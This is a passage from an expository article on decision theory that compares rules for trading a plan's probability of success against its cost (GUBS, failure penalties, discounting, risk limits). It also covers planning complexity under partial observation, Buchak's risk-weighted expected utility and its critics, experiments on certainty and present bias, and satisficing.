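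Under either convention, the agent still rejects plan A, because it compares costs only when plans are equally likely to succeed. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) prove that this kind of rule can accept any increase in cost for any gain in the probability of success, however small. Their proof uses a choice like the one between A and B. If A succeeded 99.9999% of the time and B took a billion steps, the agent would still have to choose B.

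*Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* (Crispino, 2023), a master's thesis in Portuguese, gives the example of catching a flight. Someone who wants the highest possible chance of catching it may have to leave for the airport as soon as they start planning the journey, however many hours remain.

Kolobov and colleagues recommend putting the probability of success first when failure is infinitely bad, as when climbers planning an ascent of Everest place infinite value on their lives. But such climbers would stay at home. The rule can't lead to that choice, since staying at home and dying on the mountain both count equally as failing to reach the summit.

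### Putting a price on failure

Kolobov and colleagues also consider failures with a finite penalty. In their example, someone remembers on the day of a concert that they have a ticket, and the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, while a much cheaper airline flight has a connection they might miss. Missing the concert wastes the price of the ticket, so hiring a jet to avoid the risk isn't worth it.

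Let D be the penalty for failure. Plan A has an expected cost of 2 + 0.05D and plan B costs 100, so B is better when D is above 1,960. If D is below about 2.1, the agent should give up at once, because even plan A's expected cost is higher than the penalty.

The agent must be able to pay D and give up in any state, not just in a dead end. Otherwise a state with some hope can look worse than one with none. In Kolobov and colleagues' example, a state has one action, which costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε. Its expected cost is

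ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which is more than D however large D is.

For any problem, a large enough penalty produces the same policies as first maximizing the probability of success and then minimizing cost. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find this penalty in advance, but guessing worked well in their tests on 21 problems from two planning competitions, most with unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both rules every time, and computing it was at least ten times faster than solving the probability-first problem directly.

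If the penalty for failure, D, is too low, actions with very different risks can have the same expected cost. Suppose one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a program that minimises expected cost may return either.

### Discounting the cost

A discount factor γ also keeps the cost of failure finite. If each step costs 1, an agent that reaches the goal after n steps has a discounted cost of

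(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

and one that never reaches it has a cost of 1/(1 − γ). Minimising the expected cost is then the same as maximising the expected value of γⁿ, with failure counting as zero. Plan A is worth 0.95γ² and plan B is worth γ¹⁰⁰, so B is better when γ⁹⁸ is above 0.95, which means γ above about 0.99948.

This is the rescue team's comparison between leaving and waiting, with a discount factor in place of the survival factor. The comparison is simple here because every step has the same cost. When costs vary, discounting also gives later costs less weight than earlier ones, even if the agent has no reason to care about their timing. Freire and Delgado cite earlier work which found that discounting may be unsuitable for problems with complicated costs.

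### Setting limits

A planner can also set a limit on risk and minimise cost within it. Otsubo (2024) proposes this in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* because policies that minimise the chance of failure may be too conservative. If the limit is 5%, the agent can choose plan A. If the limit is 1%, it can follow A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Its total chance of failure is then exactly 1%, and its expected cost is 80.4, compared with 100 for always choosing B. This includes the cost of failed attempts up to the point of failure.

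Otsubo's optimal policies can be lotteries of this kind. An agent that maximises expected utility never needs one, because a lottery between two plans can't be worth more than the better plan. The lottery helps here only because the limit allows a risk of up to 1% but no higher.

Another method is to set a cost limit and choose a plan with a high probability of success within it. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) recommends this for risk-averse people. Suppose plan A succeeds 95% of the time within 50 steps, while plan B never succeeds within 50 steps but is certain to succeed within 100. The choice between them can depend heavily on whether the 50-step limit is a real deadline.

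### Deriving the trade from expected utility

Freire and Delgado's own proposal is GUBS, short for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It gives each course of events a utility of

u(C) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't,

where C is the total cost, u is a bounded function that falls as cost rises, and K is a bonus for reaching the goal. The agent then maximises expected utility.

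Let u(C) = e^(−0.01C), which falls from 1 at no cost towards 0 as the cost grows. An agent in a dead end pays for ever, so failure has a utility of zero. The two plans are worth

A: 0.95 × (e^(−0.02) + K) = 0.931 + 0.95K

B: e^(−1) + K = 0.368 + K.

B is better when 0.05K is above 0.563, which means K above about 11.3.

This agrees with a general bound that Freire and Delgado prove. Let P be the success probability of the safer plan and P′ that of the riskier one. If u ranges from 0 to 1, the riskier plan is worth at most P′(1 + K), and the safer one is worth at least PK. The agent can therefore prefer the riskier plan only if

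P′/P > K / (1 + K).

For plans A and B, this requires K to be below 19, so a bonus of 19 or more guarantees that the agent chooses B, whatever the two plans cost. The agent actually switches to B at a bonus of 11.3. The bound is higher because it allows for plan A having zero cost and plan B having infinite cost.

The bound lets a designer choose K without knowing the costs in advance, which is the main advantage of GUBS over a penalty or a discount factor. The table shows the lowest setting at which the agent chooses B as B gets longer:

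| Steps in plan B | Penalty D | Discount factor γ | GUBS bonus K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,960 | 0.99948 | 11.3 |
| 200 | 3,960 | 0.99974 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 19,960 | 0.99995 | 18.6 |
| 1,000,000 | About 20 million | 0.99999995 | 18.6 |

According to Crispino's comparison, GUBS is the only rule studied that can trade a tiny loss in the probability of success for a large saving and also lets the designer limit that loss in advance. With K = 99, for instance, the agent's chance of success never falls by more than 1% in relative terms.

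The last two rows of the table show the drawback of this advantage. Because u is nearly flat at high costs, the agent hardly distinguishes 1,000 steps from a million. With K = 20, it would accept any number of extra steps to raise its chance of success from 95% to 100%. Freire and Delgado criticise probability-first rules for this same behaviour. But for a smaller gain, from 99% to 100%, the agent would replace a two-step plan only with one of at most 26 steps.

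Under GUBS, a decision can also depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. With K = 5, an agent at the start should choose plan A, but if it faces the same choice after accumulating a cost of 82, it should choose B, because the extra steps now make less difference to its utility. This makes sense if u describes the agent's preferences, but it is a mistake if the designer chose an exponential function only because it is easy to compute with.

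### Experiments with GUBS

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a grid where an agent tries to cross a river above a waterfall. It can swim and risk drifting over the waterfall, or walk to a bridge and cross safely at a total cost of 201. They varied the strength of the current and used a steeper utility function, e^(−0.1C). With K = 1, the general bound guarantees a success rate of only 50%, but the agent reached the goal more than 96% of the time at every current strength they tested.

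GUBS didn't always give the best trade-off between average cost and success. In the two weaker currents, it did about as well as a penalty or a discount factor. In the strongest current, it had a lower chance of success for the same average cost, although a flatter utility function reduced the gap.

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, made the walk risky too, by adding a 1% chance of falling in at each step along the bank. No policy could then guarantee success. They compared GUBS, again with K = 1, with a rule that put probability first:

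| Length of river | Rule | Chance of success | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Probability first | 92.1% | 47.8 |
| 50 | GUBS | 91.7% | 38.7 |
| 100 | Probability first | 96.1% | 94.0 |
| 100 | GUBS | 95.9% | 61.6 |

On the longer river, the agent accepted a 0.2 percentage point lower chance of success and reduced its cost by about a third. The results come from one artificial problem, so savings elsewhere could be much larger or smaller.

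The exact algorithm needs a lot of memory because it stores an action for each combination of state and accumulated cost. Freire and colleagues prove that, above a certain cost, the best policy puts probability first and no longer depends on the accumulated cost. That threshold was 44 on the shorter river and 123 on the longer one. Policies that could change at only five well-chosen cost levels came very close to the optimum. Crispino's later algorithm searches only the states that look relevant, and can be faster when the problem is very large or a good estimate is available to guide the search.

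### When a guarantee is easier to plan for

All these rules except probability-first ones need a price, a limit or a utility function. An agent that wants a guarantee can do without them, and in some cases it doesn't need exact probabilities either. In a finite process whose current state the agent can always see, a simple procedure finds every state from which it can reach the goal with probability 1:

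1. Delete every state from which no path leads to the goal.
2. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

From each state that remains, some path leads to the goal, and the agent can try to follow it without risking a deleted state. Let n be the number of remaining states and η the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. The agent then has at least an ηⁿ chance of reaching the goal within n steps. If it keeps trying, its chance of still not having succeeded after k rounds of n steps is at most

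(1 − ηⁿ)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as k grows.

The procedure uses only the list of possible transitions. A robot that keeps pushing a stiff door will get through with probability 1 whether the door opens on 60% of pushes or 1%, although the average number of pushes rises from 1.7 to 100. Plan A is not guaranteed to succeed whether its risk of failure is 5% or one in a billion, but the exact risk matters a great deal to an agent that only wants a 95% chance of success.

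An agent that acts on a near-certain outcome is more exposed to errors in its probability estimates than one that waits for a guarantee. But a plan that seems guaranteed can still be risky if the agent's model omits even one transition to a dead end.

The process must be finite. Suppose an agent is one step from home on an endless road, and each move takes it a step closer with probability q and a step further away otherwise. It gets home with probability 1 if q is at least one half. If q is 0.4, it gets home with probability only two thirds, although the possible moves are the same.

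With full observation, algorithms can search for a guaranteed plan or compute the highest possible chance of success in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The large difference in difficulty appears when the agent can't see its current state.

### Planning without seeing the state

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent receives signals that may not reveal which state it is in. For example, a medical planner sees test results instead of the disease. The agent therefore has to track a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in.

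An algorithm looking for a plan that succeeds with probability 1 needs to track only which states are possible at each point. The number of non-empty sets of possible states is finite but grows quickly, from 1,023 for a problem with 10 states to over a billion for one with 30. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) completes the proof that finding such a plan is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that an algorithm can do it in exponential time but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The plan may need an exponential amount of memory, whereas with full observation it needs only one fixed action for each state. If the planner looks only for plans with a small memory, the problem becomes NP-complete, according to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015).

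Planning for a fixed probability of success, such as 95%, is harder because the exact beliefs matter and there can be infinitely many of them. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) credits Azaria Paz with proving in 1971 that a basic version of this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Approximation doesn't help in general. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can always tell whether the best chance of success is above two thirds or below one third, even when one of these is guaranteed to be true.

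If some plan succeeds more than two thirds of the time, a program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one. The difficulty is proving that no such plan exists, because the program may then search forever without reaching an answer.

| What the agent wants | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| Some chance of success | Simple path search | Simple path search |
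| Success with probability 1 | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Success as close to probability 1 as it likes | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| A chance of success above a given threshold | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) summarizes known results that confirm the last three entries for partial observation. With full observation, almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide, so the second and third rows describe the same problem. Hidden information makes the two differ, much as the opponent does in hide-or-run.

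In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen as often as it likes but may mishear, and opening the tiger's door ends the game. If each sound is right 80% of the time, like the road sensor's readings, the agent is 99.9% sure once it has heard five more sounds from one door than from the other. It can get as close to certainty as it likes by listening more, but it can't succeed with probability 1.

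This game is easy to analyse. It belongs to a class of problems in which an agent that knows its current state can always work out the next one from its action and what it observes. Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best chance of success for this class. Asadi and colleagues study another class, in which each visit to a state has some chance of revealing that state to the agent. Almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide again in this class, and algorithms can approximate the best chance of success in exponential time.

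Discounting future rewards avoids the undecidability, because later rewards contribute less and less. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than 1,000 steps away keep less than 0.005% of their value, so an algorithm can ignore them with little error, though the computation may still take too long to be practical. A deadline has a similar effect. A computer may therefore be able to solve the problem for an agent with a real reason to hurry but not for a perfectly patient agent in the same situation.

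### How much disturbance breaks a winning plan

Two plans can both guarantee success in a model but differ in how well they work when something happens that the model leaves out. In an example from Grover and colleagues, a drone can take a short route beside some trees or a longer one that leaves room for a gust of wind. Both routes reach the target if the drone always moves as intended, but a single gust can push it into the trees on the short route.

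Grover and colleagues measure a plan's *breaking point*, the smallest number of disturbances that can push its chance of success to or below a required level. A disturbance replaces the agent's chosen action with another, and they assume an adversary chooses when disturbances happen. They count disturbances either on average or in the worst case. In one example, the agent needs more than a 40% chance of success. An adversary needs 1.1 disturbances on average to prevent this, but it must be able to make two.

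Some plans survive any finite number of disturbances. For these, Grover and colleagues calculate how often disturbances must occur to make the plan fail. They also show that in the most resilient plan, the choice of action may have to depend on the number of disturbances so far as well as the current state.

Their method doesn't need a probability for each disturbance, which is useful when nobody has a good estimate. But it needs a list of possible disturbances, and it treats them all as equally hard to cause. Modeling the wind as an adversary may also be too pessimistic, since real gusts aren't timed to hit when the drone is most vulnerable.

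A rough probability can show when a long guaranteed plan is less reliable than a short risky one. Suppose every step of plans A and B carries an extra 0.1% chance of a fatal accident that the model left out. Plan A's chance of success falls from 95% to 94.8%, while plan B's falls from 100% to 90.5% because it has 100 steps. Plan A is more reliable whenever the extra risk is above about 0.052% per step.

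## Does certainty deserve extra weight?

Many people would give up more to raise a chance of success from 95% to 100% than from 50% to 55%, although both increases add the same expected utility. This is called the *certainty effect*. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published choices in which the effect conflicts with maximizing expected utility, whatever value people place on the prizes.

### The Allais choices

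Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book of that name, arranges Allais's four options by event. With the prizes that most accounts use, they are:

| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| L3 | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

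Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. They won't risk a certain million for a chance of five million. But when they will probably win nothing either way, they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for the larger prize.

Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $5 million be 1, and that of $1 million be a. Under expected utility, preferring L1 to L2 requires

a > 0.89a + 0.10, which means 0.11a > 0.10.

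Preferring L4 to L3 requires

0.10 > 0.11a.

No value of a satisfies both conditions. Assuming that the second million matters less than the first only changes the value of a, so it doesn't help.

The conflict comes from the first column. In that column, L1 pays the same as L2, and L3 pays the same as L4. According to the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which expected utility satisfies, an agent choosing between two options should ignore any event in which both options have the same outcome. Without the first column, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4.

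One response is that the common choices are mistakes. Another is to keep expected utility but describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes such a proposal by Bradley and Stefánsson, in which the value of an outcome can depend on what the agent would otherwise have had. For the rescue team, failing after passing up a guaranteed rescue would then be worse than failing when there was no alternative. But with enough detail, almost any set of choices fits expected utility, so the theory no longer rules much out.

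### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak takes a third course and changes the theory. In *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent first orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The option's value is then

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. This *risk function* never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex (curves upwards), the agent gives less likely improvements proportionally less weight, and so is averse to risk.

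Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, uses an imaginary agent called Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². Suppose an option has utilities of 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4.8, but Rhoda values it at

3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14.

Rhoda's rule amounts to valuing an option at the average result she would get if she tried it twice, independently, and kept the worse outcome. A coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth 25 to her, because both tries succeed only a quarter of the time.

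Rhoda values L1 at a and L2 at 0.9801a + 0.01(1 − a), so she prefers L1 if a is above about 0.33. She values L3 at 0.0121a and L4 at 0.01, so she prefers L4 if a is below about 0.83. If a is between these limits, she has the common Allais preferences.

Buchak defends this as a theory of how people ought to choose. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes decision theories as theories of instrumental rationality, which is about whether a person's means are consistent with their ends. In expected utility theory, a choice depends on how much the person values each outcome and how likely they think it is. Buchak adds a third factor, the weight they give to what happens in worse cases compared with better ones. Two people could agree about the prizes and the odds, yet one might want to secure a decent minimum while the other wants the highest average. On Buchak's view, both are instrumentally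 rational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing a risk function to a problem of fairness among a person's possible future selves. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off selves will accept a lower average benefit for their sake. The comparison makes the attitude understandable, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks each possible self should count in proportion to its probability.

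### When the wait is safe and when it isn't

Suppose the crew is in a warm hut with plenty of food, so nobody will die during the wait, but the team values a rescue 2% less for each hour of delay. A guaranteed rescue in about four hours is then worth 0.92. If the crew instead has a 2% chance of dying each hour and the delay itself does no harm, the same wait gives a 92% chance of a rescue worth 1. The two waits have the same expected utility, but Rhoda values them differently:

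| Option | Expected utility | Rhoda's value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now, with a 95% chance of 1 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Wait safely for a certain 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Wait for a 92% chance of 1 | 0.92 | 0.8464 |

If the crew is safe in the hut, Rhoda waits, while an agent that maximises expected utility leaves now. If the crew may die during the wait, both leave now, because waiting raises the chance of losing the crew from 5% to 8%, which no amount of caution can justify.

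The second result doesn't depend on Rhoda's particular risk function. When success is worth 1 and every failure is worth 0, the formula reduces to r(p). As long as r rises with p, the option with the higher chance of success has the higher value. The break-even probability for a five-hour wait therefore remains 90.4%, however much the team dislikes risk. Unless waiting offers some protection against the worst outcome, a taste for certainty can't favour it over a plan that is more likely to succeed.

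A very small risk during the wait can change Rhoda's mind. Suppose the crew in the hut has a 1% chance of dying before the team arrives. Rhoda then values waiting at 0.99² × 0.92, or 0.9017, which is slightly less than the 0.9025 she assigns to leaving now.

Failed attempts that also kill rescuers do give Rhoda some extra reason to wait, though not much. With f as the value of a failed attempt, she should leave now if

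r(p) > (r(sᵀ) − f) / (1 − f).

With f = −2, the break-even probability for a five-hour wait rises only from 96.8% to 96.9%, and for a 24-hour wait from 87.2% to 89.1%. Rhoda gives extra weight to the danger of a failed attempt, but also to the danger that the crew will die while the team waits.

Where the wait is completely safe, there is a quick way to estimate the effect of her rule. For a small chance of failure ε,

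1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε²,

so Rhoda treats a small risk as if it were about twice as large. A 5% chance of failure costs her 9.75% of the value of success. She leaves now, rather than wait for a certain 0.92, only if her chance of success is above 95.9%, compared with 92% under expected utility.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose 100 teams face the same choice with crews in safe huts, the risks are independent, and Rhoda has to choose one policy for all of them. If every team leaves now, the number of successful rescues will probably be close to 95. Rhoda values this policy at about 93.8 rescues and waiting at 92, so she sends all the teams now, although she would tell a single team to wait. Because her rule depends on the spread of the total results, she has to decide which choices to consider together.

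### Briggs's objection about choices over time

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that preferences like Rhoda's can lead to *dominated* strategies, for which some available alternative has a better outcome in every state of the world. In one of Briggs's cases, Rhoda can get free information before making an Allais choice, along with a small bonus for accepting it.

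Suppose $1 million has a utility of 0.6 for Rhoda. She values L1 at 0.600 and L2 at about 0.592. Before choosing, she can learn whether the event with an 89% chance has occurred, and she gets a utility bonus of 0.005 for finding out. If it has occurred, L1 and L2 pay the same. If it hasn't, L2 offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Rhoda values that chance at (10/11)², or about 0.826, which is more than 0.6, so she would choose L2 over the certain $1 million.

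Rhoda can foresee that if she accepts the information, she will follow L2 with the bonus, which she now values at 0.597. She therefore refuses the information and takes plain L1, worth 0.600. But she could have accepted the information, taken the bonus and still chosen L1, which would have been worth 0.605 and left her better off in every state. Good's theorem shows that an agent that maximises expected utility never has to avoid free information.

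Buchak replies that it depends on how Rhoda chooses over time. A *naive* chooser takes whichever step looks best now and ignores what she will do later, and Buchak agrees that this is irrational. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. Resolute Rhoda accepts the information, collects the bonus and takes the million, so she avoids a dominated strategy. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed, so sophisticated Rhoda refuses the information.

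Buchak argues that the better strategy isn't available to sophisticated Rhoda, because she can never choose all of it at once. Rhoda's position is like that of two people who each make the best choice given what the other will do, yet end up with a result they both dislike. Briggs answers that the strategy is available because Rhoda can perform every step in it. In Buchak's view, this treats Rhoda's later choices as fixed when she deliberates but as open when others judge her.

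As with Eve and the apple, the question is whether it can be rational to refuse a later option for the sake of an earlier plan. If it can, Rhoda has a good answer to Briggs; otherwise, she must sometimes give something up to remain ignorant. That would be a serious drawback for a rescue team, which needs to listen to every weather report. Buchak concedes that her theory rules out combining sophisticated choice with the view that the norms of rationality apply to a person over time.

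Briggs also objects that Rhoda's decisions are harder to simplify. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Under expected utility, they can divide the cases by curse or by topping, work out the average value of each group, and combine the two. Buchak shows that Rhoda can divide the cases by curse, because every cursed case is worse than every other case. She can't divide them by topping, because each group contains both good and bad outcomes. Buchak thinks this restriction may be sensible, because the curse matters most. Even so, Rhoda will often have to consider a complicated plan as a whole.

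### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He gives each outcome a new utility that depends on the option it belongs to. These utilities reflect Rhoda's attitude to risk, so she maximises expected utility after all.

In the example with utilities of 3, 5 and 6, the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their expected value is 4.14, which matches Rhoda's valuation, but the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each of the original utilities should not change her preferences, but it makes the new utilities 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome is now below the best one instead of above it. Buchak accepts that Pettigrew overcomes an earlier objection of hers to this kind of redescription, but concludes that his numbers mix two attitudes and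 correspond to nothing recognisable in Rhoda's preferences.

Pettigrew's second argument is about accuracy. Suppose Rhoda and Eulalie can each bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet pays 100, a losing bet pays nothing and not betting pays 50. Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, values each bet at 50, while Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so Eulalie's squared errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500, or 5,000, and Rhoda's add up to 5,625 + 625, or 6,250. Eulalie's estimates, taken together, are therefore closer to the truth.

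Buchak answers that Rhoda still makes a good choice by not betting. The argument also gives equal weight to errors about good and bad outcomes, whereas Rhoda cares more about being right when the outcome is bad. Buchak thinks a decision theory should rank options, and that this doesn't require estimating how each will turn out. The reply is effective against the claim that Rhoda is irrational, but Buchak concedes that it means we can't describe Rhoda as simply trying to estimate accurately what her options are worth.

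In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences. They also reject the theories designed to permit those preferences, including Buchak's, which they think have other faults.

### Experiments on delay and probability

Economists and psychologists have studied how certainty affects choices between earlier and later rewards. Their experiments bear on *present bias*, a special preference for immediate benefits. Someone with present bias might take $100 today over $110 in four weeks, yet prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26.

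Present bias could be a form of the certainty effect, since something may go wrong before a delayed reward arrives and only an immediate one can be certain. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) gives an example in which a reward has an 80% chance of surviving each day. Choosing between 3 now and 4 tomorrow is then like choosing between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4. If both rewards are delayed by three more days, the choice is between roughly a 50% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 4. Someone who is especially attracted to certainty may take the 3 in the first choice and the 4 in the second.

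If this explanation is right, making both rewards risky should weaken present bias. Keren and Roelofsma tested this in 1995 by asking six groups to choose between a smaller, earlier sum of money and one that was 10% larger and came four weeks later. The percentages who chose the smaller sum were:

| Chance of receiving the chosen sum | Smaller sum available now | Smaller sum available in 26 weeks |
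|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

When the rewards were certain, the share of people choosing the smaller sum was 45 percentage points higher if it was available immediately than if it was delayed. The difference fell to 29 points when each reward had a 90% chance of being paid, and to 6 points at a 50% chance. Under expected utility theory, making both rewards equally risky shouldn't affect the choice, because it reduces the value of each by the same proportion.

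The money was hypothetical. Different people answered each question, so the experiment shows a change in group percentages, not individuals reversing their choices. Reddinger reports that Weber and Chapman confirmed the findings in 2005, also with hypothetical money. Baucells and Heukamp found a similar effect in 2010. Their 221 participants made 3,757 decisions, but only three led to payment. Epper and Fehr-Duda's *Risk in Time* lists two further studies, from 1992 and 1997, in which people were more patient about risky payoffs than about certain ones.

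Reddinger's own experiment used work instead of money. Online workers counted the zeros in strings of digits and could divide 360 of these tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose a division on the Monday before the first Wednesday, and again on that Wednesday, just before the work started. In the main comparison, they could exchange all 360 tasks on the first Wednesday for 288 a week later. Postponing could therefore be a reasonable choice, so workers showed present bias only if they postponed more on Wednesday than they had chosen to on Monday.

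Each worker's Wednesday choice had a 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% chance of being the one that counted. Reddinger used the choices of the 180 people who completed the study to estimate a present-bias factor, which multiplies the weight of everything in the future compared with the present. A factor of 1 means no present bias.

| Chance that the Wednesday choice counted | Present-bias factor | Standard error |
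|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

When the choice was certain to count, workers gave next week's effort only about 28% as much weight as the same effort today. This estimate differs significantly from the one for a 10% chance of counting (p < 0.001), which supports the earlier finding that risk weakens present bias. But the estimates at 50% and 100% are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.73). Most of the change came between 20% and 50%, so the experiment is weak evidence that complete certainty has an effect of its own. The estimates at 50% and 100% are also imprecise because they rely on only two choices from each worker.

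In Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, certainty made people less willing to wait, because the immediate reward was the one they could be sure of. The rescue team faces the opposite choice, between a risk now and a guarantee later. The certainty effect should favour waiting if the team trusts the guarantee, but may not if the team sees any delay as a risk. Neither Keren and Roelofsma nor Reddinger offered people this kind of choice, so their results don't show which tendency would be stronger.

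### What people do and what they ought to do

None of these percentages shows that certainty deserves extra weight. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes using a theory to predict behaviour from using it to judge whether behaviour is rational. She notes that most alternatives to expected utility began as descriptions of behaviour that need not be rational. Unlike most of these alternatives, Buchak's theory is mainly about what is rational, so it needs an argument that would hold even if few people chose as Rhoda does.

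The two tasks may even require different risk functions. Rhoda's function, which squares probabilities, fits the Allais choices but not the choices between 3 and 4 in Reddinger's example. She takes the 3 both times, because she values a certain 3 above an 80% chance of 4 (3 against 2.56) and a 50% chance of 3 above a 40% chance of 4 (0.75 against 0.64). Squaring preserves the ranking when both chances fall by the same proportion, so her function can't explain Keren and Roelofsma's results either.

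The function r(p) = 0.9p for every probability below 1, with r(1) = 1, does produce the reversal. It reduces the value of any uncertain gain by a tenth. The certain 3 is then worth more than the 80% chance of 4 (3 to 2.88), but the 40% chance of 4 is worth more than the 50% chance of 3 (1.44 to 1.35).

This function is much harder to defend than Rhoda's as a rule for the rescue team. When the crew is safe in the hut, a team following it would wait for a guaranteed outcome worth 0.91 rather than leave now with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Rhoda would leave, because for her that risk reduces the value of success by only about two parts in a billion.

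## Is settling for a good-enough plan rational?

Suppose the rescue team can reach the crew by a north road, with a 95% chance of success, or by a south road, with a 97% chance. The team takes the north road. It seems to have settled for less than the best, but this description fits three different decisions:

- The south road is impassable until a snowplough arrives in two hours, so the team leaves at once by the north road.
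- The team wanted a plan with at least a 95% chance of success, found one, and left without looking at the south road.
- The team knows that both roads are open and alike in every other respect, and takes the north road anyway.

### Giving up some probability to save time

If the plough is two hours away, the crew has a 96% chance of surviving until it arrives, so the chance of a rescue by the south road is only 93.2%. A team that leaves by the north road maximises expected utility. Waiting for the plough would be better only if it arrived within about 62 minutes.

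Time spent planning counts in the same way. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, imagine a general who must choose which of two colonels will plan a battle. One would produce a brilliant, safe plan in three days, and the other a somewhat risky plan in three hours. If the general already had both plans, he would almost certainly choose the safe one. But he must choose a colonel before either plan exists, so if time is short he should pick the quicker one.

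Hansson and Mayer conclude that no route-finding program can guarantee the best combination of route and running time, even with unlimited resources. To guarantee the shortest route, a program has to find it and then check that no shorter one exists. If the user also wants the program to finish quickly, the time spent checking makes the result worse than the same route found without checking. Finding that route without checking would take a lucky guess, however, which no program can make reliably. A program can still aim for the best result on average, as Hansson and Mayer recommend.

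People also say "good enough" when they are just being cautious. Suppose someone can have a 55-move solution to a puzzle for certain, or toss a coin for a solution of either 10 or 90 moves. The coin toss gives a shorter solution on average, at 50 moves. But if the person values 10 moves at 1, 55 moves at 0.6 and 90 moves at 0, the certain solution has the higher expected utility (0.6 versus 0.5), so they aren't settling for less by accepting it.

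### Stopping at a preset standard

Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information, proposed satisficing as an alternative to looking for the best option. In one version, a person rates each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of essays edited by Michael Byron, gives the example of a bettor who is satisfied with winning more than $100, or with losing $10 after having had a chance to win, but not with breaking even or winning $50. The rule excludes not betting, because the bettor would be certain to break even, and a bet that might win only $50.

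An option fails this test if any of its possible outcomes is unsatisfactory, however unlikely, so satisficing in this form requires a guarantee. Both roads would fail, because each carries some risk of losing the crew. To settle for a 95% chance, the team instead needs a standard for how likely success must be.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out, then takes the best meal. A subtler optimiser stops when further searching isn't worth the time and effort, like an agent deciding when to stop checking. The satisficer and the subtler optimiser may choose the same meal, but the satisficer only has to recognise a good enough meal, while the optimiser has to estimate the chance of finding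 a better one, how much better it would be, and how much time and effort the search would take.

When an agent does have these estimates, the best policy may itself be a preset standard. Suppose every ten minutes of study gives the rescue team another route, whose chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 80% to 100%. As before, a failed attempt harms only the crew. The best standard, R, is the chance of success at which looking for one more route would gain nothing:

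R = s[R + 2.5(1 − R)²],

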